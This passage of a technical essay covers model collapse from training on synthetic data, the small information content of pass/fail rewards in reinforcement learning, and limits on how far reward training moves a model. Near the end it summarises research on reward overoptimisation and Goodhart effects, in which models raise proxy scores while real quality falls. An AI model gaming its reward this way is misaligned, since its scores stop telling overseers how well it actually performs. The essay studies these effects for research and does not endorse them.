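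Rare outputs usually disappear first. An output with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples, and if it is absent, this learner can never produce it again. Averaged over many chains, each output keeps its original frequency, because sampling error raises frequencies as much as it lowers them. But each chain drifts until only one output is left. Population geneticists call this process genetic drift.

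*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that this final state is too far off to pose a present threat, because the expected number of generations needed to reach it grows in proportion to N, the number of samples per generation. The paper's estimate also multiplies N by the Shannon entropy of the starting distribution. This overestimates the time when there are many possible outputs, because all the samples descend from a single one in the first set after about 2N generations on average. Even so, a chain with a million samples per generation would need almost 700,000 generations to lose half its diversity.

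Real networks can degrade much faster, because sampling isn't their only source of error. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two others that larger samples don't remove. The network may be unable to represent the distribution it is imitating, and the training algorithm may not find the best weights.

### Replacing the data

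Shumailov and colleagues worked with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with 64 more. They then trained the next model on the continuations, which made up a data set as large as the original.

The paper measures performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training OPT-125m on real Wikipedia articles reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained without the original data performed worse, by what the paper describes as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". That could mean perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or rose by 20 to 28 points. On either reading, the later models still predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125m did before this training.

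In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. This version used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained original data may not explain the whole difference.

The text itself deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition made the models worse, doubling their perplexity.

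The researchers generated this text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random, so each data set was probably less varied than the model that produced it, even before any sampling loss. The experiment shows that such a chain degrades, but we can't use it to estimate how much of the damage comes from the 1 − 1/N effect.

### Keeping the old data

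Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when synthetic data are added to the original data instead of replacing them. They started with TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. In each generation, they trained a new model from scratch and had it generate as many tokens as the original set contained. The table gives the loss on real stories, where lower is better.

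| Model | First generation | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| The same, with less random sampling | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 12 million weights | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million weights | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 125 million weights | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Replacing the data made every model worse, especially when the sampling favoured probable text. Accumulating it made every model slightly better. That gain may simply reflect longer training, because the growing data set gave later models more training steps. But the amount of data doesn't explain the whole gap between replacing and accumulating. When the researchers replaced the data with a synthetic set that grew as fast as the accumulated one, the smallest model still got worse, reaching 2.18.

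GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data was machine-generated. The stories mattered because they came from outside the chain of models trained on earlier models' output.

A simple calculation explains the difference. Suppose each model estimates the coefficients of a linear relationship, and each new batch uses the same inputs with fresh noise. Let wₙ be the estimate after n generations. A fit to the new batch alone would give wₙ + e, where e is a new random error. If the data are replaced, that is the next estimate, so n errors of equal average size pile up. If they accumulate, the n older batches together still give wₙ, and the next estimate is the average over all n + 1 batches:

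wₙ₊₁ = wₙ + e/(n + 1).

Independent errors add up as squares, so the squared error after n generations is the first model's squared error times

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times the first model's with replacement but only 1.63 times with accumulation. With all-synthetic sets that grow at the same rate, it is about 5.2 times as large and keeps rising slowly. These figures are averages over many chains, but *Context Collapse* (2026) proved that with probability one a single chain also diverges under replacement and avoids collapse under accumulation.

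In this calculation, accumulating data limits the damage but never makes a successor better than the first model. It also doesn't always preserve variety. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulated data, and details such as glasses became rare in the generated pictures.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that some researchers think accumulation only delays collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues responded to one such paper by pointing out that the error in its graph levels off. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a chain avoids collapse if its error stays bounded, whereas others count any steady loss of diversity as collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging single chains instead of averages, since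 a developer has the resources to run only one.

### A small share of synthetic data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic result about a single round of training on mixed data. They found that as little as 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. For linear regression with d coefficients and n examples in total, the error is approximately

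σ²d/n + p²c²,

where σ² is the noise in the labels, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data is from the true one. More data shrink the first term but not the second.

The second term can be very small. With 100 coefficients, σ² = c² = 1, and 1% synthetic data, the error can't fall below 0.0001. The synthetic data add only a percent or two to the error at 10,000 examples but double it at a million, after which more data hardly help. If the synthetic share is 10%, the minimum error is 0.01, a hundred times higher, and the doubling comes at about 10,000 examples.

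They tested the idea on small networks that read handwritten digits, where the error did level off. They also trained GPT-2 on simple stories, some of which another GPT-2 had written. The synthetic stories slowed the gains from more data, and they expect the error to level off eventually. When trained only on synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones below about 10 billion tokens but worse above 30 billion.

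The result depends on c² staying fixed, which means that new real data never correct the error in the source of the synthetic data. This is the case when a developer keeps using text from one flawed model. In a chain of models, c² can shrink if real data keep arriving, because each generation can then produce better text than the last.

### How much outside data is enough?

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a chain of models that each estimate the mean and spread of a bell curve, possibly in many dimensions. Each generation adds a new batch of data, partly from the true distribution and partly from the latest model. The next model trains on all the data so far, with no labels showing which examples are real.

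They proved that whether the model's error vanishes in the long run depends on what fraction of the whole data set is newly added real examples at each generation. The error vanishes if and only if these fractions add up to infinity.

If all batches are the same size and 5% of each is real, the real data added in generation t make up about 0.05/t of the data set at that point. These fractions add up to roughly 0.05 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so 5% is enough, as is any other constant share above zero. The real share can fall towards zero in proportion to 1/ln t, but a fall in proportion to 1/√t is too fast. If no real data arrive after the start, the average squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its initial value.

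However, convergence can be too slow to be useful. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the mean falls at the same rate as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. When 90% is synthetic, halving that error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. With a million examples, 90–95% of them synthetic, identifying and discarding the synthetic ones would increase the effective amount of data about a thousandfold.

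Turgeman and Tirer also trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on CIFAR-10. With any fixed share of real pictures, image quality stayed above its starting level, and a larger share gave better results. With no new real pictures, quality never improved, but it didn't get worse without limit. When most of the new pictures were synthetic, improvement eventually stopped, which didn't fit the theory.

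These results depend on keeping old data. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), each generation trained on fresh data and samples from the current model, and errors kept building up when only 10% of the data were fresh. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), a chain's stability also depends on conditions such as the quality of the first model and the growth of the training set, and even accumulation requires some mathematical regularity.

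### Zenil's theorem and its correction

In early 2026, Zenil and colleagues claimed that a chain must collapse whenever its share of outside data tends to zero. They argued that a system relies less and less on outside data as it becomes more autonomous, and so can't keep improving itself. They corrected the claim in a revised version, using a short calculation.

Let P be a fixed outside distribution, Qₜ the model in generation t, and αₜ the share of outside data in its successor's training target:

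Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

Subtracting P from both sides gives

Qₜ₊₁ − P = (1 − αₜ)(Qₜ − P),

so each generation multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αₜ. Because 1 − α is never more than e^(−α), the fraction left after many generations is at most e raised to minus the sum of the shares. If the shares add up to infinity, the initial error disappears. If they add up to a finite number and no share is 1, some of it remains.

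Suppose the share is 1/(t + 2), starting from t = 0. The shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which tend to zero but add up to infinity. The fraction of the error left after t generations is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … = 1/(t + 1).

After 99 generations, 1% of the initial error is left, and in the limit none is.

Now suppose the share is 1/(t + 2)². The shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only about 0.64. The fraction left is

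3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = (t + 2)/[2(t + 1)],

which approaches one half. After 99 generations it is already 50.5%, and outside data will never remove the other half.

Neither chain collapses in this calculation, although the early theorem predicted that both would. The second chain settles at an equal mixture of P and the first model, and that mixture is at least as diverse as the two are on average.

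The calculation assumes perfect copying, so finite samples add another condition. Drawing N samples per generation removes a fraction 1/N of the diversity each time, and the outside data have to outweigh that loss. Zenil and colleagues show that it is enough if N × α, the number of outside samples per generation, also grows without limit. For example, if the outside share α is 1/(t + 2), then (t + 2)² samples per generation are enough. By t = 98, a generation has 10,000 samples, of which about 100 come from outside.

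The early claim is correct for this simple learner if the number of samples stays fixed and each generation replaces the last. The loss per generation then stays at 1/N, while the correction shrinks towards zero. *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025) similarly calls collapse inevitable when a system's coupling to outside sources tends to zero. This claim needs a condition on how fast the coupling falls and how much data each generation uses.

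The criterion is essentially the same as Turgeman and Tirer's, but the shares are fractions of different totals. In Zenil's model, αₜ is the outside share of the whole training target, so a share of 1/(t + 2) is enough. In Turgeman and Tirer's, a real share of 1/t in each new batch is too little, because the batch makes up only about 1/t of the accumulated data.

### Is this a second law for models?

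*Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes language models in thermodynamic terms and states that "a closed informational system converges toward homogeneity". This description fits the simple learner that copies sample frequencies, because the diversity of its outputs falls on average in every generation and it can't recover an output it has lost.

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall, but a model that loses diversity by training on its own output has falling Shannon entropy. Closed loops don't always reduce entropy, either. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) found that a model's distribution either collapses to a small set of outputs or becomes uniform over a large one. Developers can make the loss of diversity negligible over any realistic number of generations by drawing more samples, or limit it without any new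 input by keeping the original data.

Outside data can reintroduce an output that has disappeared, and selection can make a rare one more common. Suppose 1% of a model's solutions use a method that works, and before each round of training a test discards half of the solutions that don't use it. The odds of the working method double each round, so with large samples its share passes 50% after seven rounds. Selection can't bring back an output whose probability is exactly zero, but language models give every token at least a tiny probability.

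Selection can also reduce diversity, as it does here once the working method replaces the others. Unlike random sampling, it consistently favours outputs that pass the test.

### Imitation and reward

Return to the model that got 17 × 24 right in two of eight attempts. If its successor imitates all eight, its expected success rate is still one in four. If the successor imitates only the two correct attempts, its target is a distribution in which every answer is correct. Write r(x) for a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Filtering changes the target from Q(x) to

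Q(x) × r(x) / (average reward).

The best successor still matches its target exactly, but the target is now better than the predecessor. Training for reward also pushes the model towards outputs that score well instead of towards a copy of itself, though each update usually moves the weights only part of the way. The collapse theorem doesn't apply because its equation has no term for reward.

AlphaZero trained without any outside data, so under the early theorem it should have collapsed. In their revised version, Zenil and colleagues exclude self-play from their conclusion because the game's rules act as a verifier. They make the same exception for programs that rewrite code and measure its speed, and for systems that run their proofs through a proof checker.

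These cases also undermine the inference that a model will collapse if it trains autonomously. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without continuous human supervision, but the definition allows verifiers, teacher models and automated evaluators.

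## How much can a model learn from one reward?

A verifier can get a model out of the imitation loop because it checks outputs against an outside standard, but its verdicts are very short. In the usual form of reward training, also called reinforcement learning, a language model writes a rollout of thousands of tokens and gets a single pass-or-fail grade at the end.

### At most one bit

Let X be whatever the model needs to find out, such as the correct answer, and R the grade. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, and R has only two values, so

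I(X;R) ≤ H(R) ≤ 1 bit.

If the model passes with probability p, then

H(R) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂[1/(1 − p)].

The model that gets 17 × 24 right in two of eight attempts has a ¼ probability of passing and a ¾ probability of failing. A pass provides 2 bits and a fail provides 0.415 bits, for an average of 0.81 bits per grade. A grade provides less information if the verifier makes mistakes. At a pass rate of 50%, a verifier that is wrong one time in ten provides an average of 0.531 bits instead of 1.

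(As with usable information, the bits here describe the uncertainty of a learner that can't yet work out the answer.)

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared these amounts with what a model gains from seeing the correct answer, as it does in pretraining. If the model gave that answer probability p, seeing it provides log₂(1/p) bits.

| Pass rate | Average bits from a pass/fail grade | Bits from seeing the answer |
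|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 | 13.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

The last row describes an untrained model that picks at random from 100,000 tokens. In Patel's example, the model has to complete "The sky is". In pretraining it sees the right word, "blue", but in reward training it learns only that its random guess was wrong, and it may need 100,000 guesses to find the right one.

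On average, seeing the answer provides at least as much information as the grade, because anyone who knows the answer can grade the attempt. At pass rates above 50%, the two formulas give a higher figure for the grade. At 90%, for example, they give 0.47 bits for the grade and 0.15 for the answer. These figures are not directly comparable, because the grade's is an average over passes and fails, while the answer's covers only the case in which the model's most likely answer was correct.

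Patel also assumes that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same computation. A model that started from random guesses would then spend most of its training in the lower rows of the table, where each grade provides almost no information.

Low pass rates also make training erratic. Many algorithms subtract the average reward for a question from each rollout's reward. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update favours or discourages that rollout. If all the rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With eight rollouts, this happens 10% of the time at a pass rate of 25%, and 92% of the time at a pass rate of 1%.

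Developers therefore look for tasks that the model passes about half the time. Self-play provides such tasks automatically, because the model plays an opponent of its own strength and wins about as often as it loses. Patel thinks this helps explain why self-play has worked so well.

### Bits per token

A rollout receives one grade regardless of its length, but the compute it uses depends on its number of tokens. Ord compared the two kinds of training on this basis in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

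In pretraining, a model learns from every token. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each one can carry at most about 16 bits. A model that knows how common each token is has about 11 bits left to learn per token, and one that can also use the context has about 3. Ord takes 3 bits as typical for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he estimates that GPT-4 has 10¹² weights, or about 3 × 10¹³ bits of memory, and trained on 10¹³ tokens, which comes to 3 bits of memory per token.

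Ord bases the estimate for reward training on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its first version used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and a later version used 23,000. At those lengths, a pass/fail grade provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that each rollout uses a million tokens, which lowers the limit to less than one bit per million tokens. By these estimates, pretraining offers at least 30,000 times as many bits per token as reward training on AIME problems, and at least 3 million times as many as reward training on the longer tasks.

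The gap is smaller if we count only what a model can learn, because much of the remaining uncertainty in text is noise that no model could predict. Finzi and colleagues' ceiling of 9 × 10¹⁰ bits of structure in a trillion tokens averages 0.09 bits per token, which would cut Ord's ratios to about 900 and 90,000.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less than a signal contains. Ord also notes that graders can give partial credit, and that some bits are far more useful than others. Whether a solution worked nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly ever does.

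Ord's best guess is that the scarcity of information in rewards limits the range of tasks a model improves at, but not how much it can improve at each one. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that developers weren't thinking about, so each new model surprised them. Reward training can take a model far beyond human level at one task, as it did in Go, but DeepMind's early Atari programs usually got worse at learning one game after training on another. Ord therefore expects fewer unplanned abilities as reward training becomes a larger share of total training.

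### Do training curves show the shortage?

A month later, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* used published charts to estimate how much reward training improves a model. When OpenAI let its first reasoning model, o1, use 100 times as much computation to answer each question, its AIME score rose from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reward training raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reward training. The curve for OpenAI's next model, o3, roughly fits this pattern.

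Combining this with older estimates, Ord concludes that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million times as much reward training. The early gains added little to total computation because developers started with so little reward training. If reward training goes from 1% of pretraining's computation to 10%, total computation rises by 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase in reward training multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before this became too expensive.

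Ord had linked the poor scaling to the shortage of bits. In an online discussion, a reader objected that if reward training needs 10,000 times as much computation throughout, its curve on a logarithmic chart shifts sideways without changing slope. The curve would flatten only if the shortage got worse during training. Ord agreed that the theory didn't quite fit the data.

It may still explain part of the pattern, because rollouts get longer as training goes on. DeepSeek-R1's rollouts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total computation grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many updates. If skill also rises with the logarithm of the number of updates, an improvement that would otherwise need 100 times the computation needs 10,000 times. Ord estimated a million times, so either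 something else must account for the rest, or the estimate, which rests on a few charts mostly from one company, is too high.

METR's time horizons have kept growing quickly since Ord wrote, so poor scaling has not stopped progress on software tasks. The time horizons don't show how much of that progress came from reward training.

### How small can the update be?

If rewards supply few bits, a model shouldn't need to change many numbers to store what it learned from them. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), written with John Schulman, tested this using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A:

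W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed constant. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A a single row. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, training then adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

The lab used rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and the harder MATH. Rank-1 LoRA, with 3 million adjustable numbers, reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, to within the noise. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so the grades contained at most 320,000 bits, or about a tenth of a bit per adjustable number. In a larger test with Qwen3-8B on the DeepMath problems, the two methods had almost identical learning curves, and under both the model began to backtrack and check its own work.

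Small LoRAs fell behind full training when the lab trained models to imitate large sets of written examples, as one would expect if text carries more bits than rewards. But LoRA matched full training on smaller sets of examples, so a match alone doesn't prove that the training signal carries very little information.

Thinking Machines Lab also derives the limit from the data processing inequality. In policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models on rewards, each update is the advantage multiplied by a direction, which is the change in the weights that would make the rollout more likely. Given the training history, this direction doesn't depend on what the verifier rewards, because the model generates the rollout before the verifier grades it. All new information about the verifier's standard therefore comes through the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values,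 the update carries at most log₂ B bits about that standard, even if it changes a trillion weights.

By this count, the 5.3 million rollouts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, provided at most 5.3 million bits. That is about 670 kilobytes, smaller than many phone photos.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the directions in which each weight matrix has its largest effects and combines them using fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only a few numbers that set the strength of these combinations, and many layers can share the same numbers.

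Reward training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by adjusting just 13 parameters (26 bytes), and to 95% with 120 parameters. Training the model to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation requires a model to store the wording of each solution along with the method, since nothing marks which parts matter. In reward training, features unrelated to success average out over many rollouts. They note that the comparison might change if the model itself wrote the solutions it imitated.

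They also trained the same model on the hardest problems in a larger maths collection. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Untrained | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | All 7.6 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| Average of six tests | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

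So 13 numbers achieved two-thirds of the average gain from full training, and 196 numbers achieved 87% of it.

On GSM8K, the untrained model scores 76% in the first experiment but 88.2% in this table, which takes its baseline from earlier work. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore come from details of the test, such as the required answer format. The gains on harder tests are more convincing, although AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

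Llama models needed about ten times as many adjustable numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Small updates worked best on large models. All the tests were in maths. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training mainly changed the style, for instance by encouraging longer answers. Whether reward training can do more than bring out existing abilities is a separate question.

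The 26 bytes also measure only the size of the finished update. Finding that update took many more bits, since the first experiment graded about 90,000 rollouts (four for each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes).

### Few bits, well aimed

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, found arguments like Ord's convincing and was puzzled that reward training worked at all. Models can improve noticeably after as few as ten updates of reward training, while ten updates of pretraining achieve practically nothing. In July 2026, Millidge proposed that this is because nearly all of the few bits that rewards supply concern success at the task, while most of the many bits that pretraining supplies help to predict incidental words.

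Millidge points out that reward training usually works better than having a model imitate its own successful rollouts, even though imitation gives it a target for every token. The data processing inequality makes this less surprising. The model wrote those tokens itself, so they contain no new information about the task. The only outside information is which rollouts passed. Reward training uses that too, and it can also use the failed rollouts, which imitation discards.

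However, a grade contains noise as well as signal. A rollout can fail because the model left a correct answer outside the required box, and the update then discourages 10,000 tokens of good reasoning along with the formatting error. Training has to average over many rollouts to separate the good reasoning from the error.

Millidge agrees that rewards provide few bits, and thinks that few bits suffice only if the base model is already close to the desired behaviour. The arithmetic of Ashby's intelligence amplifier supports this. If a model uses the right method in one attempt out of 1,000, it needs about 1,000 graded attempts to find it. A method that takes 100 bits to specify would turn up about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so the model would never find it through pass/fail grades alone.

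This may be why programs that learned Atari games from scratch needed so much practice. They had to learn everything from rewards, including how to interpret the screen, whereas a person can learn the same game in minutes. A language model has already learned a great deal in pretraining. Developers often add "mid-training", in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want, so that it succeeds often enough for rewards to be useful.

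The number of bits is a poor guide to the size of an improvement, even when bits are scarce. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) considers a developer who trains eight models and uses a verifier to pick one. The choice adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the verifier. But with only two candidates, one perfect and one poor, a single bit is enough to pick the perfect one.

### Partial credit

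Finding the right setting for a lock with 20 switches, each up or down, takes about 500,000 tries on average if the only feedback is whether the lock opens. If the lock also displays how many switches are right, 20 more tries after the first are enough, because flipping one switch raises or lowers the score and so shows which position is correct. Each of those tries provides a full bit of information, whereas a try without the score provides almost none until the lock opens.

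Partial credit therefore helps most when a task has parts that a grader can score separately. Scoring on a finer scale doesn't help much by itself. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits of information, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

### Written feedback

A written comment can contain far more information than a score. At 3 bits per token, a 50-token comment contains about 150 bits, and it can include which step went wrong and why.

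In *STRIDE*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained two models together, one that solves problems and one that comments on each step. The commenting model is rewarded only for judging correctly whether the final answer is right. When the solver fails and the commenting model judges the answer wrong, the solver retries from the first faulty step and from each earlier step, with the comments added to its input. The update depends only on whether the new final answers are correct. If a bad comment makes every retry fail, all the advantages are zero, so the comment does no harm.

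They compared this with two other methods on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The model initially averaged 25.8% on five maths tests. Pass/fail rewards raised its average to 37.0%, numerical scores for each step to 46.1%, and written comments to 51.1%. The differences were smaller on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, which started at 27.5% and reached 32.3% with pass/fail rewards, 33.5% with step scores and 36.0% with written comments.

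Not all of this gain came from the words. A breakdown on the MATH-500 test shows what each part of the method added:

| Retries after a failure | Score without comments | Score with comments |
|---|---|---|
| None (pass/fail rewards only) | 74.6% | – |
| From the first faulty step | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| From every step up to the faulty one | 79.1% | 84.6% |

Retrying from many points added 4.5 percentage points without any comments, and the comments then added another 5.5.

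The comments also helped with problems on which every ordinary rollout had failed, where the solver could learn nothing from pass/fail rewards. After reading the comments, the solver got 6.8% of these problems right, and the reward could then reinforce those solutions. But a comment can't contain information that its source lacks. The commenting model learned from the same right-or-wrong labels, so anything else it contributed must have come from its earlier training. When Zhang and colleagues used a commenting model without any of this joint training, the score was only 75.2%. An expert or a compiler can supply facts that neither model has.

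The same experiments offer some evidence on Ord's prediction of narrow gains. With pass/fail rewards alone, the Qwen model's average score on tests of logic, code, common sense and tables rose from 52.8% to 57.6%. The benefit spread beyond maths, but this 4.8-point gain was less than half the 11.2-point gain in maths.

### Observations during the rollout

An AI agent that runs a program sees error messages and test results before it gets a grade. These can carry thousands of bits about the world, which Ord's count of one bit per rollout leaves out. The Thinking Machines proof also assumes that the direction of the update doesn't depend on the unknown standard. That assumption can fail when the rollout reveals the standard, for example by including the output of the tests that will decide the grade.

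A policy gradient update makes only limited use of such observations, because it just makes whole rollouts more or less likely. Thinking Machines Lab points out that other algorithms could learn much more from each rollout by training the model to predict what it will observe. Patel compares this with an entrepreneur whose company fails. The failure provides one bit, but the entrepreneur has also learned a great deal about customers, staff and suppliers. Because a learner can't keep everything it sees, *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) develops a theory of what information an agent should seek and retain.

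### Natural selection

Evolution also learns from something like pass/fail grades, since an animal either survives to reproduce or doesn't. In 1999 the physicist David MacKay modelled a population in which fitness is the number of good genes, out of G, and the less fit half of each generation dies. With mutation alone, the population gains about one bit per generation. With sex, it gains about √G bits, because mixing the parents' genes keeps the spread in the children's fitness at about √G. Sex can combine good genes from many separate animals, much as a training update combines the grades of many rollouts.

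For humans, this would mean up to 10,000 bits per generation. Worden (2022) rejects the figure in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*. In MacKay's model, genes earn partial credit, like the switches on the lock that displays a score, but an eye missing one essential part doesn't work at all. Worden counts information in an animal's traits instead of its genes and puts the limit at about log₂(N/2) bits per generation for a pair with N offspring, which is one bit when N is four.

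Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a general limit on how fast selection can accumulate information in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They found that selection gains the most bits for a given variation in fitness when it acts weakly on each gene, as it does on traits that depend on many genes with small effects. Such traits are common, so MacKay's assumption may be less unrealistic than Worden thinks.

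## How far can reward training move a model from its starting point?

Reward training changes how often a model produces each possible output. Relative entropy measures the size of that change and limits how much the average reward can rise, no matter how many grades the model has received.

### A limit on the gain

Let Q be the starting model's distribution over outputs, P the trained model's, and D the relative entropy D(P||Q) in nats. Suppose the rewards for the starting model's outputs have a standard deviation of σ and follow a bell curve, or at least have tails that are no heavier. Then

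average reward of P − average reward of Q ≤ √(2σ²D).

To prove this, multiply the probability that Q gives each output by e^(tr), where r is the output's reward and t is any positive number. Then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The relative entropy between P and this new distribution works out to D − t × (average reward of P) + ln Z. It can't be negative, so

t × (average reward of P) ≤ D + ln Z.

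If the tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, ln Z is at most t × (average reward of Q) + t²σ²/2. Substituting this and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ D/t + tσ²/2.

This inequality holds for every positive t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2D)/σ, where it equals √(2σ²D). Doubling the maximum gain therefore takes four times as much relative entropy.

The simplest way to raise the reward is to generate n outputs and keep the best. Rank each output by u, the fraction of the starting model's outputs that score lower. For a single output, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while for the best of n it has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

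D = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or less if some outputs have equal scores. For the best of 16, D is at most ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.83 nats, so the gain is at most 1.92 standard deviations. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the actual gain is 1.77. Picking the best of a million raises the limit only to 5.06 and the actual gain to about 4.86.

With pass/fail rewards, the smallest change that makes a model always succeed is to remove its wrong outputs and scale up the probabilities of the right ones. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash?* that this takes a relative entropy of −ln c nats, where c is the original pass rate. For the model that gets 17 × 24 right in two of eight attempts, that is 1.39 nats. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would need 13.8 nats. So a model can go from near-certain failure to certain success with a modest relative entropy, provided that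 training finds the right outputs.

### Heavy tails and imperfect rewards

If very high rewards are much more common than a bell curve predicts, Z can be infinite for every t, and the proof then gives no limit. Suppose the probability that a reward exceeds r is 1/r³, for any r above 1. The standard deviation is then about 0.87, and one output in 10¹⁸ scores above a million. A new model could copy the old one 99.9% of the time and produce only those extreme outputs the other 0.1% of the time. Its relative entropy to the old model would be at most 0.04 nats. The bell-curve formula allows a gain of 0.25 at that relative entropy, but the average reward would rise by about 1,500.

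Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to its starting point and becoming no more useful. The learned reward models they examined seemed to have lighter tails, so such errors may not explain most failures in practice.

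Real quality can also fall when the tails are light. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict its scores. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large one first rose and then fell. With d = √D, the large model's score for best-of-n followed

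d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at d = 2.5, or the best of about 1,400 outputs, and is back at its starting level at d = 5. Reward training followed a similar curve, with ln d in place of the d inside the brackets. Larger reward models and more training data for them made the real gains bigger.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in algorithms that learn directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model. Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and used only the lowest score, which almost eliminated the decline for best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that groups of reward models help but don't solve the problem, because the models often make the same mistakes. The decline Gao and colleagues measured therefore comes from an imperfect reward, and a better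 reward can postpone it.

### Does training use up entropy?

With an accurate verifier, training can still stall because the model stops trying different things. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, described this as a trade of policy entropy for performance. They fitted the formula

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is the score on test problems, H is the policy entropy, and a and b are constants for a given model and data set. When the entropy reaches zero, the score reaches its ceiling, b − a.

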